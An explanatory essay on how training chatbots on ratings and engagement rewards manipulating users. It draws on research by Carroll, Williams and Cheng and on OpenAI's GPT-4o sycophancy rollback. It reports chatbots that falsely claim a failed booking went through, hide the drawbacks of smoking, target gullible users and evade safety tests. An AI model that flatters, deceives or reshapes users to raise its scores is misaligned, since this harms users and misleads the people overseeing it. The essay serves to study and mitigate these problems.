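Suppose that a chatbot gives three kinds of reply. Ratings are out of 10, and the benefits are in made-up units.

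| Reply | Share before training | Rating | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Accurate | 49% | 7 | 5 |
| Flattering and false | 1% | 9 | −4 |

Before training, replies that users rate 7 or higher benefit them by 4.8 units on average, and other replies by only 1, so a high rating is a good sign. The developer then trains the chatbot to get the highest ratings it can, and it ends up giving only flattering replies. The average rating rises from 5.5 to 9, while the average benefit falls from 2.9 units to −4. Users still rate replies the same way, but a high rating is no longer a good sign because false flattery, which used to be rare, is now common.

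### A better evening, a better answer or a different user

Arthur plays chess on an app every evening, and the app then asks him how much he enjoyed it. If the developer trains the app to raise the enjoyment he reports, the app could do so in three ways.

The app could improve his evenings, for example by finding opponents close to his strength. He would enjoy the games more and say so.

The system could also get higher ratings for the same evenings by choosing when to ask. Arthur rates his enjoyment more highly just after a win, so an app that asks him only then will get higher scores, although he enjoys chess no more than before.

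The app could also change what Arthur enjoys. He likes long games, but good opponents for them are hard to find. If the app offers him one-minute games for long enough, he may come to love them and find long games dull. Because the app can supply one-minute games endlessly, he would then have a good time every evening and truthfully report it.

A better instrument, such as Edgeworth's hedonimeter, would also record the evenings when Arthur lost, so the app would gain nothing by choosing when to ask. But it would still show that the changed Arthur is having more fun. If something has gone wrong for him, measuring his pleasure more accurately won't detect it.

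### A model of a user who can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model cases like this by letting an action affect both a person's reward now and the state in which the person will judge later actions. In Arthur's case,

reward this week = R(θₜ, aₜ)

tastes next week = θₜ₊₁ = T(θₜ, aₜ)

where aₜ is what the app offers in week t and θₜ stands for his tastes that week. In the general model, θ includes anything that affects how someone evaluates things, such as beliefs and emotions.

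Suppose that, with Arthur's original tastes, a week of long games is worth 1 to him and a week of one-minute games is worth −1. One week of one-minute games is enough to change his tastes. After that, a week of one-minute games is worth 2 to him and a week of long games is worth −1.

If the developer scores the app one week at a time, the score is R(θₜ, aₜ), which doesn't include T. Training then can't reward the app for how this week's games affect Arthur's tastes, and the app will offer long games because they score 1 and one-minute games score −1. The app could still change his tastes as a side effect. If one-minute games were a novelty worth 1.5 in the first week, the app would offer them because 1.5 is more than 1, and he would lose his taste for long games.

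If the developer adds up the scores over many weeks, each later reward depends on T, so changing Arthur can pay.

| Weeks counted | Long games throughout | One-minute games throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 52 | 52 | 101 |

From the fourth week on, the best policy is to accept one bad week to get a user who is easier to please. With a discount factor and no end date, this policy is also best when the weekly factor is above 2/3, which corresponds to a horizon of about three weeks.

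Carroll and colleagues give a more disturbing example. Showing conspiracy theories to a man, Bob, lowers the total reward by 100 units at first, because he doesn't want to see them, but raises it by 100 units each time once he believes them. Over more than two steps, the policy that maximizes reward always turns him into a conspiracy theorist. They also prove a general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states and can't return to the original one. If the person can give a higher average reward after changing than they could before, then changing them maximizes reward over a long enough horizon.

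A short horizon isn't always safer, though. Clickbait gets clicks but later makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will keep serving it. A system with a longer horizon will stop, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But if a kind of influence takes ten weeks to work, a system trained on single weeks can't learn to use it deliberately. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

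It can also be hard to tell how long the horizon is. Suppose a company trains a chatbot only on immediate ratings, but tests ten versions and keeps the one with the most users after two months. It may well keep a version that happens to make people dependent on it. The company has then selected for a two-month effect, even though no training step used data from beyond the next reply. The long-term value methods at Spotify and Pinterest lengthen the horizon openly, which at least makes the risk easier to see.

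### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Companies had trained chatbots for engagement by 2023. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. They trained the chatbot on the simulated users' ratings, collected more, and repeated the process, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

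In one task, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to get better feedback by telling them that the booking had gone through, or by talking them out of the trip, even though nothing had been booked.

In another task, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users tried it. Training rewarded the chatbot for changing what users did, even though the conversations were only two turns long. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic.

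The researchers also simulated therapy-like conversations in which only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their worst habits. Even when these were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background and gave most other people sensible advice. A company that looked at average behaviour would see little wrong in such a case. However, the researchers wrote the hints to suggest gullibility or overdependence, so real people may be harder to identify. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify such users if they exist and show recognisable signs, but it doesn't show how many there are.

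### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It began to roll the update back three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them to please them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse. The company said that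 each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it didn't say how much the ratings or any other change contributed to the problem.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial had relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. If flattery had raised the ratings in training, it would raise them in the trial too, so the trial wasn't an independent check.

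OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help if people soon tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But if flattery makes people less willing to tolerate disagreement, measuring satisfaction over a longer period could reward flattery even more.

### Advice that people like

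Sycophancy continued after that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When forum members had decided that the poster did, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

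In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot were about 1.0 points more convinced that they had been in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 0.5 points higher and were about 0.6 points more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings or return visits could therefore make users more self-righteous without intending to.

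The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the study had no neutral chatbot. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues described earlier, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Perhaps much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found arose because disapproval made people contrite. Or perhaps neutral replies aren't neutral, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read them as mild approval. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions straight after the chat, so we don't know how many later apologised.

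Ibrahim and colleagues offer better evidence that a chatbot can change the people who will later judge it. After one conversation about a problem with an agreeable chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Over three weeks, they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. Most people prefer to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the agreeable chatbot than in the neutral group. These effects are small, and the researchers only instructed the chatbot to agree with people and did not train it to produce lasting changes. But most of these effects could bring users back to the chatbot, and if they did, a developer who trained it on return visits would be rewarding them.

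### Whether the changed user has gained

A hedonist can say that the app was good for Arthur. Over a year he gets 101 units of pleasure instead of 52, and he is never unhappy after the first week. Teachers and friends also often change what we enjoy. The bus driver who became a birdwatcher is not worse off just because his earlier self would have found his weekends dull.

Hedonists can still object if Arthur loses more pleasure elsewhere than he gains in the app, perhaps because he gives up his chess club, where everyone plays long games. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, it can do this more easily by soothing her worries about her health than by changing her diet. A hedonist would count the illness that might follow, but has to approve of the soothing if it would still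 give Alice more pleasure over her whole life, just as with people who have learned to be content with very little.

Someone who judges by the user's original preferences can say that Arthur liked long games and would have refused the change. This standard also gives the right answer for Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a believer, it implies that the system should keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from Parfit, in which Derek most wants to be a poet, although he knows it wouldn't make him happy, and hates it once he becomes one. Going by his original preferences, his assistant should push him into poetry and keep him writing through years of misery.

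The figures in Arthur's table can't settle the matter. If we replace long games with television and one-minute games with swimming, the same table describes a man who hated his first week at the pool and has loved it ever since. Most of us would think the app had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose figures could also describe a change most people would welcome.

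People who value autonomy would ask how the change came about. The swimmer may have asked for help getting fit, whereas Arthur only asked for a game. If the app had suggested one-minute games, explained why, and kept offering him long ones, his new taste would be his own in a way it wouldn't be if long games had become hard to find. Gabriel and colleagues similarly argue that relationships with AI assistants should preserve autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. A hedonist could correctly reply that a friend who gets you into jazz doesn't explain himself first, but you can usually tell what your friend is doing, and he hasn't tested his approach on a million other people.

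### Judging by earlier preferences

A developer could ask users what they want at the start and keep training the system on those initial answers. The system would then gain nothing by persuading people to give different answers later, but it could keep Derek miserable and keep Bob believing conspiracy theories. Updating the answers every few months doesn't fully solve this, because Bob may give the same answers each time. The developer could instead use the preferences people would have developed without the system, but training would then never reward the system for helping someone want something better.

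Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either allows influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing. Their most careful proposal lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would find the result at least as good as having no system. For Arthur, this would allow better-matched opponents, which he would want whatever kind of game he preferred. It would rule out converting him to one-minute games, but also the swimming, since the man who preferred television would object. The developer would also have to know the preferences of people who don't exist yet.

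### Auditing and training

A company could also train on other things and use its welfare measure only to check the results. If it surveys people's moods and friendships after six months and never trains on the answers, a chatbot can't learn to exploit mistakes in the survey. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block a launch if expert testers or other indirect evidence raised concerns about a model's behaviour, even if users seemed to like the model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits for sycophancy before release.

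Denton and colleagues want to use long-term evidence as a training goal. They have a good reason, because a company that knew certain replies left people lonely would be foolish to keep rewarding those replies. But once the company trains on a loneliness survey, a better score may mean only that the chatbot has taught people to describe their lives more cheerfully. The company could train on some long-term measures, such as lost sleep, and keep others, such as how often people see their friends, for audits.

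An audit can also lose its independence gradually. Suppose a company tests 20 versions that are equally good for users, with a random error in each result that has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If it releases the version with the best result, that version will look, on average, about 0.19 points better than it is. The company can correct for this by testing the winner again on new users. Retesting does not solve the problem if the company keeps adjusting the chatbot until it passes, because it is then training on the audit by hand.

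An average can hide harm to the people who most need protection. If 98% of users gain 0.2 points and 2% lose 5, the average user still gains about 0.1. An audit therefore has to check separately how people who are isolated or easily led are affected. Standard tests may not be enough to detect the harm. The manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before the training. Adding safety examples to the training improved their scores on safety tests but left them almost as harmful. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

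### Using several measures

It is harder for an AI system to raise ratings, mood, sleep and time with friends together by cheating than to raise any one of them. But OpenAI was already using several signals when the GPT-4o update went wrong, and a new one shifted the balance. If a developer adds the measures together, a large gain in ratings can offset a drop in time with friends. It would be safer to require that no measure other than ratings gets worse, though someone still has to decide how large a drop counts.

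Several measures can also share a weakness. If a chatbot wrongly convinces a man that his brother was holding him back, that one belief may lead him to report a better mood, more confidence and greater satisfaction with his friendships. Asking his friends would therefore help more than asking him another question.

### Forbidding some means of influence

Finally, a company can rule out certain behaviour even if it would raise the score. It could bar a chatbot from lying about a booking, claiming feelings it doesn't have, urging someone to hide conversations from their family, or making people feel guilty for leaving. People with different theories of welfare can agree on such rules. Even a hedonist has reason to support them, because a company that thinks manipulation is making its users happier is probably relying on figures the manipulation has distorted.

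Rules of this kind restrict much less than a ban on all influence, which would stop a tutor from teaching anyone to enjoy algebra. But they allow Arthur's app to change his tastes by honest suggestion, and someone who thinks Arthur's original preferences should decide the matter will find them too weak.

Warning people about the risk isn't enough. According to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, researchers have shown that even a rational user who has been warned can spiral into delusion with a sycophantic chatbot. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted advice less if they thought it came from an AI, but the advice influenced them just as much.

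Harm can also come from a long series of acceptable replies. China's rules on humanlike AI services address this more directly than most by calling for providers to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social contact. A company would need to look at months of use to know whether it was complying. An auditor who read one message at a time might well approve everything the chatbot wrote to the man who fell out with his brother. It was reasonable to tell him that he had been patient and that he didn't owe anyone a phone call that night, but he heard something like it on most nights for six months.
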